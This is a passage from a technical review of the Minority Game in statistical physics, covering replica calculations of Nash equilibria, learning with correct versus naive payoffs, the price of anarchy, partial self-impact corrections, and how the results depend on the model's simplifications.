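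| α | σ²/N, naive agents | σ²/N, lower bound at an equilibrium | Σ | Equilibria with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.895 | 0.675 | 0.141 | about 10⁶ |
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.190 | 0.206 | about 10⁹ |
| 0.3374 | 0.114 | 0.001 | 0.318 | about 6 × 10¹³ |
| 0.1 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.499 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

(The naive value at α = 0.1 is for slow learners who start with equal scores.)

As α goes to zero, Σ approaches ln 2, so the number of equilibria grows almost as fast as the number of corners. This fits the game without tables, where about one configuration in six is a near-even split when there are 101 agents. With few patterns, there are few imbalances to control, and controlling them uses up only a small part of the agents' freedom. For very large α, Σ levels off at about 0.122, so even agents who can barely coordinate have exponentially many equilibria.

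The calculation averages the number of equilibria, not its logarithm, so a few rare strategy assignments could inflate the result. De Martino and Marsili checked this by going through every configuration of games with up to 20 agents, about a million configurations at the largest size, and found very good agreement with the formula. This is reassuring, but the games were small. At α = 1 the formula predicts only about 60 equilibria for 20 agents, and an effect that grows with the population might not be visible at that size.

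### Many valleys

With so many separate minima, one number cannot describe the overlaps of all pairs of replicas. The simplest improvement, called one-step replica symmetry breaking, sorts the replicas into groups. Two replicas in the same group have an overlap $q_1$, and two in different groups have a smaller overlap $q_0$. The equations determine the group size along with the overlaps.

De Martino and Marsili solved these equations numerically for the minimum of σ² and found that the behaviour changes at α = 0.0901. Above this value, the loss per agent is positive and $q_1=1$, so replicas in the same group are in exactly the same state, while those in different groups are in different equilibria with similarity $q_0$. Below it, the loss per agent is zero in the limit of a large population, and even replicas in the same group differ. In the replica-symmetric formula, the loss reaches zero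 at α = 0.318 instead.

De Martino and Marsili compared the one-step value of σ²/N with simulations and found that it agreed very well, much better than the replica-symmetric formula did. They acknowledge that the two values are not quite equivalent, because the theory gives the loss in the best equilibrium, while a simulation ends in whichever equilibrium the agents happen to reach.

De Martino and Marsili expect the exact solution to need infinitely many steps of replica symmetry breaking. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the standard spin glass, each further step raises the estimated ground-state energy towards the true value from below. If the same is true here, the loss in the best equilibrium lies between the one-step value and the simulated one. These two values are close, so agents who reach an arbitrary equilibrium would lose little more than they would in the best one.

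### Learning with the correct payoffs

The learning that does reach Nash equilibria gives each table the payoff it would really have earned:

$$U_{s,i}(t+1)=U_{s,i}(t)-\frac{a_{s,i}^{\mu(t)}\left(A_{-i}(t)+a_{s,i}^{\mu(t)}\right)}{P} .$$

The derivation for naive agents carries over with $A_{-i}$ in place of A. The average equation of motion is

$$\frac{dm_i}{d\tau}=\Gamma\,(1-m_i^2)\,\frac{\partial\bar u_i}{\partial m_i}=-\tfrac12\,\Gamma\,(1-m_i^2)\,\frac{\partial\sigma^2}{\partial m_i} ,$$

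so these agents descend the slope of σ² where naive agents descend the slope of H. Biologists know the equation as replicator dynamics. In a population with several types, it describes how a type's share grows in proportion to the difference between its success and the average. Here the types are an agent's two tables, and their shares are the probabilities of playing them.

Every corner is a fixed point of this equation, because the factor $1-m_i^2$ vanishes there, but only corners that are Nash equilibria are stable. At any other corner, some agent's unused table earns more than the one it plays. If the agent plays the other table even rarely, that table's score catches up and the agent moves away from the corner.

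The two kinds of learning can lead to very different outcomes, even in the game with one pattern and two agents. Suppose the first agent starts with a slight preference for its first table, $y_1=0.1$, and the second starts with none. Slow naive learning takes them to 0.05 and −0.05, where they still choose almost at random and their combined loss is 1.995. With correct payoffs, the second agent learns to avoid the side that the first slightly favours, which makes that side even better for the first. The difference between them grows until they always choose opposite sides and lose nothing.

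If the second agent had held the preference instead, the pair would have ended in the mirror-image equilibrium. Marsili and colleagues find that the initial scores also determine which equilibrium is reached in a large game. For fast learners, the outcome presumably also depends on the order in which patterns come up early on, because a few large score changes can push an agent toward one strategy before the changes average out.

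With the linear payoff, the only extra information an agent needs to score its tables correctly is the size of A. Knowing A, the agent can subtract its own action, add the action its other table prescribes, and work out the payoff that table would have earned.

The next table compares the outcomes for the two kinds of learners, following a list by Marsili and colleagues.

| | Naive agents | Agents who score correctly |
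|---|---|---|
| Choice of table | Some agents keep switching | Every agent settles on one table |
| Resting states | One above α = 0.3374, a connected region below | Exponentially many separate states at any α |
| Effect of the initial scores | None above α = 0.3374; below it, they affect the loss | They select the equilibrium |
| More agents, same patterns | The loss per agent falls until α = 0.3374, then usually rises | The loss per agent keeps falling |
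| More tables per agent | The loss falls slightly, then rises towards the coin-flipping level | The loss falls towards zero |

Where the patterns come from also matters more when agents score correctly. If the pattern is the record of recent winners, agents who always play the same table respond to a given record the same way every time, so the sequence of records soon repeats in a cycle. The agents then face only the roughly √P patterns in the cycle and can coordinate much better. Naive agents keep switching tables at random, so nearly all records keep occurring.

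### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists use the price of anarchy, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, to measure how much a group loses through selfish behaviour. It is the ratio between the group's best possible total payoff and its total payoff at an equilibrium, usually the worst one. In the Minority Game without tables, 101 agents flipping coins lose a total of 101 per round and a near-even split loses 1, so the ratio of the losses is 101. For the best equilibrium, the ratio is 1.

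Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2008), in *Correlated Anarchy in Overlapping Wireless Networks*, adapted the idea to mobile devices that choose among several wireless access points. A device's download speed falls as more devices use its access point. All devices receive the same random broadcast signal, which serves as the information pattern, and each has a few randomly prepared tables that assign an access point to each signal. With two identical access points, this is exactly the Minority Game.

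They could not use a ratio, because they measure payoffs relative to a perfectly balanced network, where the total is zero. They defined the price of anarchy as the difference between the perfect balance and the best equilibrium, scaled so that random choice scores 1. With M signals, N devices, B access points and two tables each, their replica-symmetric result is

$$\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{N}{\pi M(B-1)}}\right)^2$$

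when M(B − 1)/N is above 1/π, and zero otherwise. For B = 2 this is the lower bound from above. With as many signals as devices, the price is 0.19 for two access points, 0.52 for five and 0.66 for ten, so adding access points makes coordination harder. It makes no difference whether some access points are faster than others, provided that devices prepare their tables in proportion to the speeds. Simulations with 50 devices followed the formula closely.

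Mertikopoulos and Moustakas use the best equilibrium because, according to one of their theorems, learning with correct payoffs always leads there. But the proof relies on the total payoff never falling during learning, which guarantees only that the devices end at a local maximum. In the two-point case, which is the Minority Game, the number of these maxima grows like $e^{0.206N}$ at α = 1, and different initial scores lead to different ones. Their formula still fits the simulations because typical equilibria are nearly as good as the best one.

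Whether the formula measures anarchy is also doubtful. The best equilibrium minimises σ², so a central planner who assigned a table to each device could do no better. The loss of 0.19 arises because each device has only two random tables. Selfishness adds only the difference in loss between the equilibrium that agents reach and the best one, which is small for agents who score correctly. Naive scoring adds more, raising the loss per agent to 0.346 at α = 1. The price of anarchy is usually defined by the worst equilibrium, so it would have to include equilibria with mixed strategies, which could be considerably worse than the pure ones.

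### States that freeze and games that never settle

In the parallel Minority Game, where each agent can move between only two of D locations, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) write the unevenness of the crowd as the energy of a spin glass. The construction is the one used for tables, with locations in place of patterns. The number of agents at location l is a fixed part plus a sum of $d_i^{(l)}s_i$, where $d_i^{(l)}$ is half the difference between agent i's presence there (1 or 0) under its two choices. Squaring these numbers and summing over locations gives couplings between agents who have a location in common, and fields from the uneven popularity of the locations.

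A frozen state in simulations need not be a Nash equilibrium. Tyagi and colleagues say that these states are precisely the local minima of this energy, but the simulations behind their claim support only a weaker one. In those simulations, reported in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games* (Vemula and Biswas, 2025), agents in 101 locations followed three different rules for leaving a crowded place, and only one rule made them freeze. Under that rule, an agent compares its present location with what it remembers from its last visit to the other one. Some agents stay in the more crowded place only because they remember the other as worse, although it has since emptied, and an agent with up-to-date information might well move.

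Vemula and Biswas nevertheless found that this rule gave the most even crowds of the three, especially in large populations. Outdated memories stop agents from all rushing to the same empty location at once.

A computer that knows everyone's options can find the most even arrangement quickly by searching for chains of moves that improve the current one. Such a chain exists whenever the arrangement is not the best possible. For example, Cat moves to the empty location and Ann then moves to the place Cat left. The agents get stuck because each considers only its own next move. Tyagi and colleagues also describe finding the most even arrangement as NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is likely to exist, but that is true of spin glasses in general and not of this one.

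Agents can also fail to settle at all. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, each of N players chooses between two actions and plays the same action against every other player, with random payoffs for each pair. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, let the players learn from correct average payoffs but gradually forget old ones:

$$\frac{dm_i}{dt}=(1-m_i^2)\Big[\sum_j A_{ij}m_j+h_i-\rho\ln\frac{1+m_i}{1-m_i}\Big] .$$

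Here $A_{ij}$ is how much player i gains by matching player j's action, $h_i$ is a bias towards one action, and ρ measures how fast players forget. The Minority Game with correct scoring has the same equation, except that there is no forgetting, $-J_{ij}$ replaces $A_{ij}$, and the field has the opposite sign. Since $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$, two agents who crowd each other lose equally, and both gain if either moves away.

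Chan and Galla use the correlation c between $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$ to vary how far the interests of each pair of players agree. At c = 1 both players gain equally, either from matching or from differing. At c = −1 one wants to match and the other wants to differ, as in matching pennies, so whatever they do, one of them would rather change. When players forget quickly, learning settles at a single fixed point, which is not in general a Nash equilibrium because forgetting pulls every player towards an even mix of the two actions. When players have long memories, learning typically has many fixed points if interests agree, as in the Minority Game, and fluctuates endlessly if they conflict.

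Without bias, and with payoffs scaled to a standard size, the single resting state becomes unstable when ρ falls below (1 + c)/2. For a correlation of c = −0.5, the threshold is 0.25. In simulations with 100 players at this correlation, all players settled into choosing between the two actions with equal probability at ρ = 0.3, but play never settled at ρ = 0.1. A random bias towards one action makes learning more stable, because players who strongly prefer an action respond less to other players.

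## Agents who partly allow for their own impact

Agents who score their tables naively minimise H, and agents who score them correctly minimise σ². Marsili and colleagues connected the two cases with a small bonus. In every round, each agent adds η/P to the score of the table it has just played:

$$U_{s,i}(t+1) = U_{s,i}(t) - \frac{a_{s,i}^{\mu(t)}A(t)}{P} + \frac{\eta}{P}\,\delta_{s,s_i(t)} ,$$

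where δ is 1 for the table in use and 0 for the idle one. Naive scoring overrates the idle table by about 1 per round on average. A bonus of η = 1 cancels this error, η = 0.5 cancels half of it, and η = 0 is the original game. With a negative η, the agent overrates its idle table even more.

De Martino and Marsili use a more exact correction, which subtracts 2η from the idle table's credit only on patterns where the tables disagree. The tables disagree about half the time, so the gap between the scores drifts at the same average rate, and the long-run results are the same.

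### What the agents now minimise

An agent plays its first table a fraction (1 + $m_i$)/2 of the time and its second a fraction (1 − $m_i$)/2. The bonus therefore moves the gap between the scores by $\eta m_i$ per unit of τ, in favour of the table that the agent already prefers. Adding this to the drift for naive agents gives

$$\frac{dm_i}{d\tau} = -\frac{\Gamma}{2}(1-m_i^2)\left(\frac{\partial H}{\partial m_i}-\eta\, m_i\right) = -\frac{\Gamma}{2}(1-m_i^2)\,\frac{\partial H_\eta}{\partial m_i} ,$$

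$$H_\eta = H+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_i(1-m_i^2) .$$

The sum is the random part of the group's loss, σ² − H, because $\overline{\xi_i^2}$ is about 1/2. So

$$H_\eta = (1-\eta)\,H+\eta\,\sigma^2 .$$

As η goes from 0 to 1, the function that the agents minimise changes steadily from the predictability to the total loss.

The bonus has a stronger effect on the energy landscape. H is convex, and the bonus subtracts $\eta m_i^2/2$ from it for each agent. For negative η, this adds upward curvature, so $H_\eta$ has a single minimum at every α. For positive η, it adds downward curvature, so $H_\eta$ may have many separate minima unless H curves upwards strongly enough.

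### Why an agent gains from the bonus

Consider one agent whose opponents have settled into a steady pattern of play, and let d be the true advantage of its first table over its second, per round. A naive agent sees an advantage of d − m. With the bonus it sees d − (1 − η)m, so its scores tie at

$$m = \frac{d}{1-\eta} ,$$

or the agent freezes if this lies outside the range from −1 to 1.

The part of the agent's payoff that depends on m is dm/2. If d = 0.4, a naive agent has m = 0.4 and this part is 0.08 per round. At η = 0.5, the agent has m = 0.8 and this part is 0.16. From η = 0.6 to η = 1, the agent always plays the better table and this part is 0.20, its maximum. The payoff therefore rises with η until the agent always plays the better table, then stays constant. Marsili and colleagues prove the same for any number of tables. As η grows, an agent with many tables drops the weaker ones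 and plays the best of the rest more often.

The bonus is too large when η > 1. If an agent is playing the worse table and the other is better by |d|, it sees its own table ahead by η − 1 − |d|, so it never switches if |d| < η − 1. At η = 1.5, it can stay permanently with a table that earns 0.4 less per round than the other. Which table it gets stuck with depends on initial scores and early chance events.

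The group also gains when agents correct more of their scoring error. At a minimum of $H_\eta$, a small change in η shifts the predictable loss H and the random loss R = σ² − H so that dH = −η dR, and the total loss therefore changes by (1 − η)dR. Raising η gives random loss more weight in $H_\eta$, so R falls, and the total falls with it as long as η is below 1. By contrast, agents who hold more tables can make everyone worse off.

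This argument follows a single minimum as η changes. If there are several, agents may end up in one that isn't the lowest.

### With many patterns, the loss falls smoothly

The replica calculation changes in only one place. Each agent's energy gains a term −ηs²/2, so the one-agent problem becomes to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1+\chi}\left[\frac{s^2}{2}-\frac{x\,s}{\lambda}\right]-\frac{\eta s^2}{2}, \qquad -1\le s\le 1 .$$

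The solution is again x divided by a threshold and cut off at −1 and 1, but the threshold is now

$$\lambda_\eta = \lambda\,[1-\eta(1+\chi)] .$$

The formulas for Q and the fickle fraction f keep their form with $\lambda_\eta$ in place of λ, and the equation for the susceptibility becomes

$$\frac{\chi}{1+\chi} = \frac{f}{\alpha\,[1-\eta(1+\chi)]} .$$

At α = 1 the loss per agent is 0.346 for naive agents, 0.304 at η = 0.093 and 0.270 at η = 0.176. All of the improvement comes from less random switching. Between naive agents and those at η = 0.093, the loss per agent from random switching drops from 0.198 to 0.154, while H/N rises slightly, from 0.148 to 0.150.

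Marsili and colleagues varied η from negative to positive values in simulations on either side of the critical value of α, 0.3374. At α ≈ 0.63, the loss changed continuously through η = 0, as the theory predicts. At α ≈ 0.079, the loss dropped abruptly at η = 0.

### With few patterns, any bonus cuts the loss at once

The earlier game with one pattern and two agents has the same jump. Its predictability is $(m_1+m_2)^2$, which is zero whenever $m_1=-m_2$, so naive agents can rest anywhere on this line. The two tables always disagree here, so $\overline{\xi_i^2}$ is 1 and, on the line,

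$$H_\eta = 2\eta\,(1-m_1^2) .$$

If η is negative, the lowest point is the middle of the line, where both agents flip coins and together lose 2 per round. If η is positive, the lowest points are the two ends, where the agents always choose opposite sides and lose nothing. Only the sign of η matters, because H is flat along the line.

A large game below the critical α has the same structure, except that the states with H = 0 form a connected region instead of a line. A tiny positive η hardly affects H, so the agents stay at H ≈ 0, but they now move within the region towards larger values of $\sum_i m_i^2$. This sum curves upwards in every direction, so it can have a local maximum only at an extreme point of the region. The connected set of resting states therefore breaks up into separate points.

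At an extreme point, at most P agents still mix their tables. Each adds at most 1/2 to the loss and the other agents add nothing, so the loss per agent is at most α/2. For α = 0.079 this bound is 0.04, compared with a loss of 0.46 per agent for slow naive learners who start with equal scores. The ground-state energy is continuous at η = 0, but Q and σ² jump.

How far the loss falls depends on the agents' earlier state. Slow learners with strong initial preferences are already at an extreme point and lose only about α/3 each, so they have much less to gain. Fast learners have the most to gain. Marsili and colleagues report that when naive agents crowd together, the loss can fall by several orders of magnitude. The bonus removes crowding because it drives the scores of an agent's two tables apart, and an agent whose scores are far apart no longer reacts to the last imbalance.

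A very small η takes a long time to take effect, though. Only the bonus moves the agents along the flat directions, so this movement takes on the order of 2/(Γη) units of P rounds, or about 200,000 rounds for Γ = 0.1, η = 0.01 and P = 100 patterns.

Marsili and colleagues compared their simulations with a numerical search for the minimum of $H_\eta$. The results agreed well for η between about −0.2 and 0.5 but differed outside this range. They attribute the difference to their small simulated populations.

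*Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets* analyzes the case without information patterns, where agents only choose sides and each has its own $\eta_i$. If all the $\eta_i$ are positive and N is even, the agents learn to split into two equal groups and lose nothing, whereas naive agents with equal initial scores lose N per round. With 101 agents and $\eta_i$ below 1, 100 of them split evenly and the last one flips a coin, for a total loss of 1.

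With tables, agents also reach Nash equilibria before η gets to 1. A state in which each agent has committed to one table is stable as long as no idle table's naive score exceeds that of the table in use by more than η. A Nash equilibrium allows a difference of up to 1, so for η between 0 and 1 every such stable state is an equilibrium. When all agents have committed, the random loss is zero and $H_\eta$ equals σ², so the lowest committed state is the same for every η. In De Martino and Marsili's one-step solution, all agents commit at any positive η when α is below 0.0901, but at larger α they commit only when η exceeds 1/(1 + χ).

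### Where the single solution stops being valid

When there are many patterns, H curves upwards and still has a single minimum after a small bonus is added. A larger bonus splits this minimum into several. The replica solution should then fail, because it assumes that all pairs of replicas are equally similar. The de Almeida-Thouless test can be used to locate the point of failure.

The test changes the overlap of one pair of replicas and adjusts the other overlaps so that the changes for each replica add up to zero. Whether the replica-symmetric solution is stable against this change depends on how much each agent's $m_i$ fluctuates in the one-agent problem at low temperature. β times the variance of s tends to a fixed positive number for a fickle agent, and to zero for a frozen agent because the energy holds s at the end of its range.

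De Martino and Marsili carried out this calculation and printed the condition for the boundary as

$$\alpha\,[1-\eta(1+\chi)]^2 = 1 .$$

Heimel and De Martino found an error in the last step. The 1 on the right is what one gets by giving every agent the fluctuations of a fickle one. Since frozen agents contribute nothing, the right side should be the fickle fraction:

$$\alpha\,[1-\eta(1+\chi)]^2 = f .$$

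The two versions of the condition disagree most at small η. The corrected one meets η = 0 where α = f, the critical point, and Marsili and colleagues had already stated, without giving the calculation, that the boundary starts there. The printed one meets η = 0 at α = 1, which would mean that an infinitesimal bonus destroys the single minimum at, say, α = 0.63. This is wrong because H has a unique minimum there, with positive curvature in every direction open to the fickle agents, and a tiny bonus can't change that.

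The corrected line has a simple closed form. Because $\lambda_\eta^2(1+Q)=\alpha[1-\eta(1+\chi)]^2$, the condition can be written as

$$\lambda_\eta^2\,(1+Q) = f .$$

This contains only $\lambda_\eta$, and it is the equation that fixes λ at the critical point. So the threshold is 0.436 everywhere on the line, with f = 0.3374 and Q = 0.772. Write u = 1 − η(1 + χ). The condition gives u = √(f/α), and the equation for the susceptibility gives χ/(1 + χ) = f/(αu), which is also u. Hence 1/(1 + χ) = 1 − u, and since η(1 + χ) = 1 − u,

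$$\eta = (1-u)^2 = \left(1-\sqrt{\frac{0.3374}{\alpha}}\right)^2 .$$

Random matrix theory confirms this. The smallest eigenvalue of the couplings between fickle agents is ½(1 − √(f/α))², and the smallest curvature of H in the directions open to them is twice that. The bonus lowers the curvature by η in every direction, so the minimum becomes flat in the direction of smallest curvature when η = (1 − √(f/α))², which is the equation of the line.

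The table shows the loss per agent for naive agents, on the instability line, and at the replica-symmetric lower bound for η = 1.

| α | σ²/N at η = 0 | η on the line | σ²/N on the line | Lower bound at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.895 | 0.666 | 0.704 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.176 | 0.270 | 0.190 |
| 0.63 | 0.219 | 0.072 | 0.178 | 0.084 |
| 0.3374 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.001 |

The replica-symmetric formulas are reliable for η up to the value in the third column. At α = 10, the printed condition would have put this limit at 0.56 instead of 0.67. The limit reaches η = 1 only as α goes to infinity, so replica symmetry fails at every finite α for agents who correct their scores fully (η = 1).

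### Remembering early disturbances

Heimel and De Martino found the error while studying the dynamics of the same game. They applied the generating functional method to the version in which agents average their score updates over all patterns. The bonus adds one term, $\alpha\eta\,s(t)$, to the equation for the effective agent's score gap.

The steady-state solution rests on three assumptions. Correlations and responses depend only on the time between two events. The total response to a small push, χ, is finite. The effect of a push at any fixed early time eventually disappears, a property called weak long-term memory. The resulting equations are the same as the replica-symmetric ones, with Q replaced by the persistent correlation, which measures how similar an agent's choices are at two widely separated times.

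Simulations were run for values of η from −1 to 0.7 and averaged over 50 deals of the tables. For negative η, they agreed with the theory at every α. For positive η, they agreed until the persistent correlation reached about 0.772 and then diverged from it.

At η = 0 the theory fails because the susceptibility χ diverges, but for positive η it stays finite. At α = 1 on the line, for example, χ is 1.39. Heimel and De Martino also saw no ageing, the slow drift typical of spin glasses in which a system responds differently the longer it has been running. This left the third assumption as the possible cause of failure.

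A push early in the game can make an agent freeze who would otherwise have stayed fickle, or the reverse. The frozen agent keeps its table for ever, which shifts the fields on the other agents, so the effect of the push can last. A push applied later has no such effect, because by then the frozen agents' scores are far apart. Heimel and De Martino therefore added a small permanent part to the response, depending only on when the push occurred, and asked whether it could sustain itself. To first order, the total permanent response must equal itself multiplied by

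$$\frac{f}{\alpha\,[1-\eta(1+\chi)]^2} .$$

If this factor is below 1, the only solution is zero. When it reaches 1, a permanent response to early disturbances becomes possible. This is exactly the corrected condition for the replica solution to become unstable.

They tested this with pairs of 450-agent games that had the same tables but slightly different initial scores. After 500 steps they averaged each agent's choices over the last 300 and computed the mean squared difference between the two copies. They repeated this for 100 deals at α = 1, 2 and 4 and several values of η. The copies ended in the same state when the persistent correlation was low, and in different states as it approached 0.772. If the disturbance came at step 500 instead of at the start, the copies still ended in the same state.

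A small difference already appeared slightly below 0.772, probably because the smallest possible disturbance is a change to one agent in 450. The runs in these tests lasted at most 1000 steps, so they don't exclude a very slow drift. In the usual theory of spin glasses, replica symmetry breaking and ageing go together. Heimel and De Martino suggest that the game may differ because its dynamics lack detailed balance, the property of physical systems in equilibrium that every transition occurs as often as its reverse.

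The same effects occur together without any bonus if each agent sees only part of the population. In *Statistical Mechanics of Dilute Batch Minority Games with Random External Information*, Galla let agents score their tables against the summed actions of a random subset of the others. If the links are mutual, so that agent j sees agent i whenever i sees j, memory again sets in exactly where the replica solution becomes unstable, while χ stays finite. At α = 0.2 the loss jumps as the subsets grow to include everyone. If the links in the two directions are independent, memory never sets in.

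Galla attributes this to the directions in which the scores can move. In the original game, all agents respond to the same A, so their scores can move in only P independent directions. Agents who subtract part of their own action, or who see different subsets, each respond to a slightly different A, so their scores can move in any direction.

### Populations with different values of η

If the crowded phase depends on agents responding to the same A, giving every agent a bonus should destroy it, but giving only one agent a bonus should not. *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* examines the cases in between, where a fraction q of the agents is naive and each of the others draws its own η at random between −1 and 0.

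A phase with H = 0 exists for every q above zero. It shifts to smaller α as q falls and disappears only when no naive agents are left. The calculated H agreed with simulations averaged over five random draws of the strategy tables.

This is because the gap between an agent's scores drifts at the rate $\eta_i m_i$ when every average $\langle A^{\mu}\rangle$ is zero. If $\eta_i$ is negative, the drift brings $m_i$ back to zero, so the agent ends up playing both tables equally. Only the fickle naive agents can still adjust to cancel the bias on each pattern, and the critical point comes where their number equals the number of patterns. The equations put the critical point at α = 0.109 when half the population is naive and at 0.337 when everyone is. Halving the number of naive agents therefore cuts the number of patterns whose bias the population can cancel to about a third.

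If agents with positive η make up a finite fraction of the population, then as α falls, memory appears to set in before the susceptibility can diverge, and the game never reaches the kind of unpredictable phase that naive agents produce.

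## How far the results depend on the model's simplifications

The solved game is simpler than the one Challet and Zhang invented, and much simpler than a market. The information pattern is drawn at random, payoffs are proportional to the imbalance A, and every agent holds two strategy tables, plays in every round and reacts to the same A. Two results might depend on these simplifications. One is that naive agents settle at the minimum of an energy function, and the other is that this minimum is not a Nash equilibrium.

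### Patterns made from past results

In the original game, the pattern is the record of the last M winners. Each round removes the oldest result and adds the newest, so with M = 3 the record 011 can only become 110 or 111. If both sides win equally often after every record, then after M rounds the record is a series of M fair coin flips, and all P records occur equally often. In 1999 Cavagna compared real records with random ones and claimed, as quoted by Challet and Marsili, that the game's properties "are completely independent from the memory of the agents".

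Marsili and colleagues agreed at first. They measured the entropy of the frequencies with which naive agents produce each record, as a fraction of its maximum, and found that this fraction approached 1 as P grew. But the maximum is ln P, so the fraction approaches 1 even if the frequencies stay equally uneven. If they vary by about half of their average, the fraction is only 1.7% below 1 at P = 1024.

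Challet and Marsili later showed that the frequencies do stay uneven above the critical point. There, some records have a favoured winner. The record 010 can only follow 001 or 101, so if side 0 usually wins after both of them, 010 comes up more often than its share. Let ε be the favoured side's winning frequency minus its losing frequency, averaged over records. If A is Gaussian, their integral for ε works out to

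$$\epsilon = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{H}{\sigma^2-H}} .$$

The bias ε towards the favoured side is zero at the critical point, about 0.45 at α = 1, and close to 0.5 when α is very large, where the favoured side wins three times out of four. The relative variance of the frequencies is estimated to be ε²/(1 − ε²), so at α = 1 their standard deviation is about half their average.

Uneven frequencies have a similar effect to reducing the number of patterns. In simulations with 256 records, σ²/N and H/N were therefore lower with real records than with random ones, and more agents froze. Challet and Marsili included the uneven frequencies in the replica calculation and made it self-consistent, since the biases determine the frequencies, which determine H and σ², which determine the biases. Solving their equations at α = 1 (with a missing factor restored in one of them) gives σ²/N ≈ 0.32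 instead of 0.346 and H/N ≈ 0.13 instead of 0.148. The critical point does not move, because the biases vanish there.

So naive agents still minimise H, with each pattern weighted by its frequency, and they misjudge their own impact by as much as before. Below the critical point, Challet and Marsili found the same averages for real and random records, but the order of events can differ. Chau, Chow and colleagues report in *Multiple Choice Minority Game With Different Publicly Known Histories* that Ho and co-workers found differences in the dynamics there too. In a crowded game, fast learners tend to reverse the winning side each time a record returns. Each record then tends to appear twice in 2P rounds, with each side winning once, so every table wins half the time and all the scores return to their starting values. Replacing the real record with a random signal destroys this cycle.

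The origin of the patterns matters far more at a Nash equilibrium, where every agent has committed to one table and the records therefore soon repeat in a cycle. If each record led to a random one of the P records, the chance after t steps that the next one had already appeared would be about t/P, and these chances would add up to 1 after about √(2P) steps. Consistent with this estimate, Marsili and colleagues found cycles whose length grows like √P.

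When the cycle contains T records, the effective control parameter α is T/N instead of P/N. For 1000 agents and 1024 records, T is around 30, so α drops from about 1 to about 0.03. The equilibrium loss per agent is then almost zero, and it is even smaller in larger populations because T/N shrinks like 1/√N. Marsili and colleagues expect the same for agents who only partly allow for their impact, provided η is large enough at the given α for all of them to commit.

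These states are equilibria only in a restricted sense, because correct scoring still treats the sequence of patterns as fixed. When A is close to zero, one agent's switch can change the winning side and send the game into a different cycle. The agent's scores omit this effect.

### Payoffs that ignore the size of the imbalance

The original game awarded one point for winning, regardless of the size of the majority. Marsili and Challet extended the solution to scores that change by $-a\,g(A)$ for a general function g. On a given pattern, A is roughly Gaussian with mean $\langle A^{\mu}\rangle$ and variance D = σ² − H. If G is the function whose derivative is g, naive agents minimise the average of G(A) over patterns and over this Gaussian distribution, with D held constant. For the linear payoff, G = A²/2 and its average is (H + D)/2, so minimising it is the same as minimising H.

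For the one-point payoff, G = |A|, and the energy of a pattern with bias m is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D}{\pi}}\;e^{-m^2/2D}+m\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2D}}\right) .$$

(Marsili and Challet print a rescaled version that has D where it should have 2D.) The group's total loss per round is A² with the linear payoff and |A| with the one-point payoff. So in both games, naive learning lowers the group's loss, but not the part that agents could remove by switching less.

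The new energy is convex, so it still has a single valley, but D must be found as part of the solution. Marsili and Challet also could not prove that σ² is independent of the learning rate above the critical point, although any dependence in their simulations was very weak.

Near the critical point, the biases are small compared with √D and the energy reduces to a constant plus a multiple of m². It therefore has its minimum where H does, and the critical α stays at 0.3374. Far above that point, a large bias earns a table little more credit than a moderate one, but this changes the frozen fraction only slightly. At large α the fraction falls like $e^{-3\alpha/2\pi}$, or $e^{-0.48\alpha}$, instead of $e^{-0.5\alpha}$. The early simulations showed a much slower decline, with 0.37 in the exponent, and the change of payoff explains little of the difference.

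The gap from Nash equilibrium remains when payoffs depend only on which side wins. One agent can then change the winner only when everyone else splits evenly, which happens in about one round in 23 with 1001 agents and σ²/N ≈ 0.35. In those rounds a naive agent gives a point to an idle table that would have lost one. This overstates the idle table's payoff by about 0.04 per round on average. At α = 1 the true difference between an agent's tables is typically only about 0.02 per round, so the error matters about as much as it does with linear payoffs.

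### More than two tables

With S tables per agent, the replica calculation still ends with one agent, who now receives S Gaussian numbers $z_s$, one for each table. It chooses the probabilities $\pi_s$ of playing them by minimising

$$\sum_s \pi_s^2+2y\sum_s z_s\pi_s ,$$

where y plays the part of 1/λ. The agent mixes its better tables and drops the rest. The solution puts the critical α, which rises by about 1/2 for each extra table, at about S/2 − 0.66. Marsili and colleagues found this formula numerically, to high accuracy, but could not prove it.

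Counting the unknowns and equations shows that the average agent uses α + 1 tables at the critical point. This equals S/2 + 0.34, or slightly more than half of the tables it holds.

For a single agent, extra tables are an advantage. Suppose everyone else holds two tables at α = 1, and one agent always plays the best of its own. After the others have adapted to it, this agent loses about 0.21 per round on average if it holds two tables, but gains about 0.16 if it holds ten. (The earlier estimate that an agent needs more than 750 tables to make a profit left out the others' adaptation.)

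If everyone holds ten tables, the critical α rises to 4.34 and the same game is deep in the crowded phase. H is then zero and the whole loss comes from random switching. For slow learners who start with equal scores, the replica equations give

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} \approx 1-\frac{S-1}{S\,(S-1-\alpha)}$$

as long as nearly all the tables stay in use. With S = 10 and α = 1 this is 0.89, compared with 0.346 when everyone holds two tables.

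Agents who score their tables correctly do not have this problem, because their loss keeps falling as they hold more tables. The ground-state mapping therefore holds for any S, and the naive state moves further from the Nash equilibria once S is large enough to push the game into its crowded phase.

### Agents who can stay out

In a market, nobody has to trade all the time. Barato and colleagues model this by giving each speculator a single table and letting it trade only while that table's score is not negative. Producers behave predictably, and speculators exploit this. The speculators still minimise H. With one producer per pattern, the market becomes unpredictable when there are more than about 4.15 speculators per pattern.

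When Barato and colleagues' steady buyer stops after five rounds per pattern, its effect on the price depends on the phase. With 400 patterns and one speculator per pattern, the price stayed permanently higher after the buyer stopped. With five speculators per pattern, it returned to where it would have been without the buyer. The permanent change was proportional to the size of the order, whereas studies of real markets find that the impact of a large order grows like the square root of its size. Barato and colleagues attribute the difference to their assumption that prices change in proportion to A.

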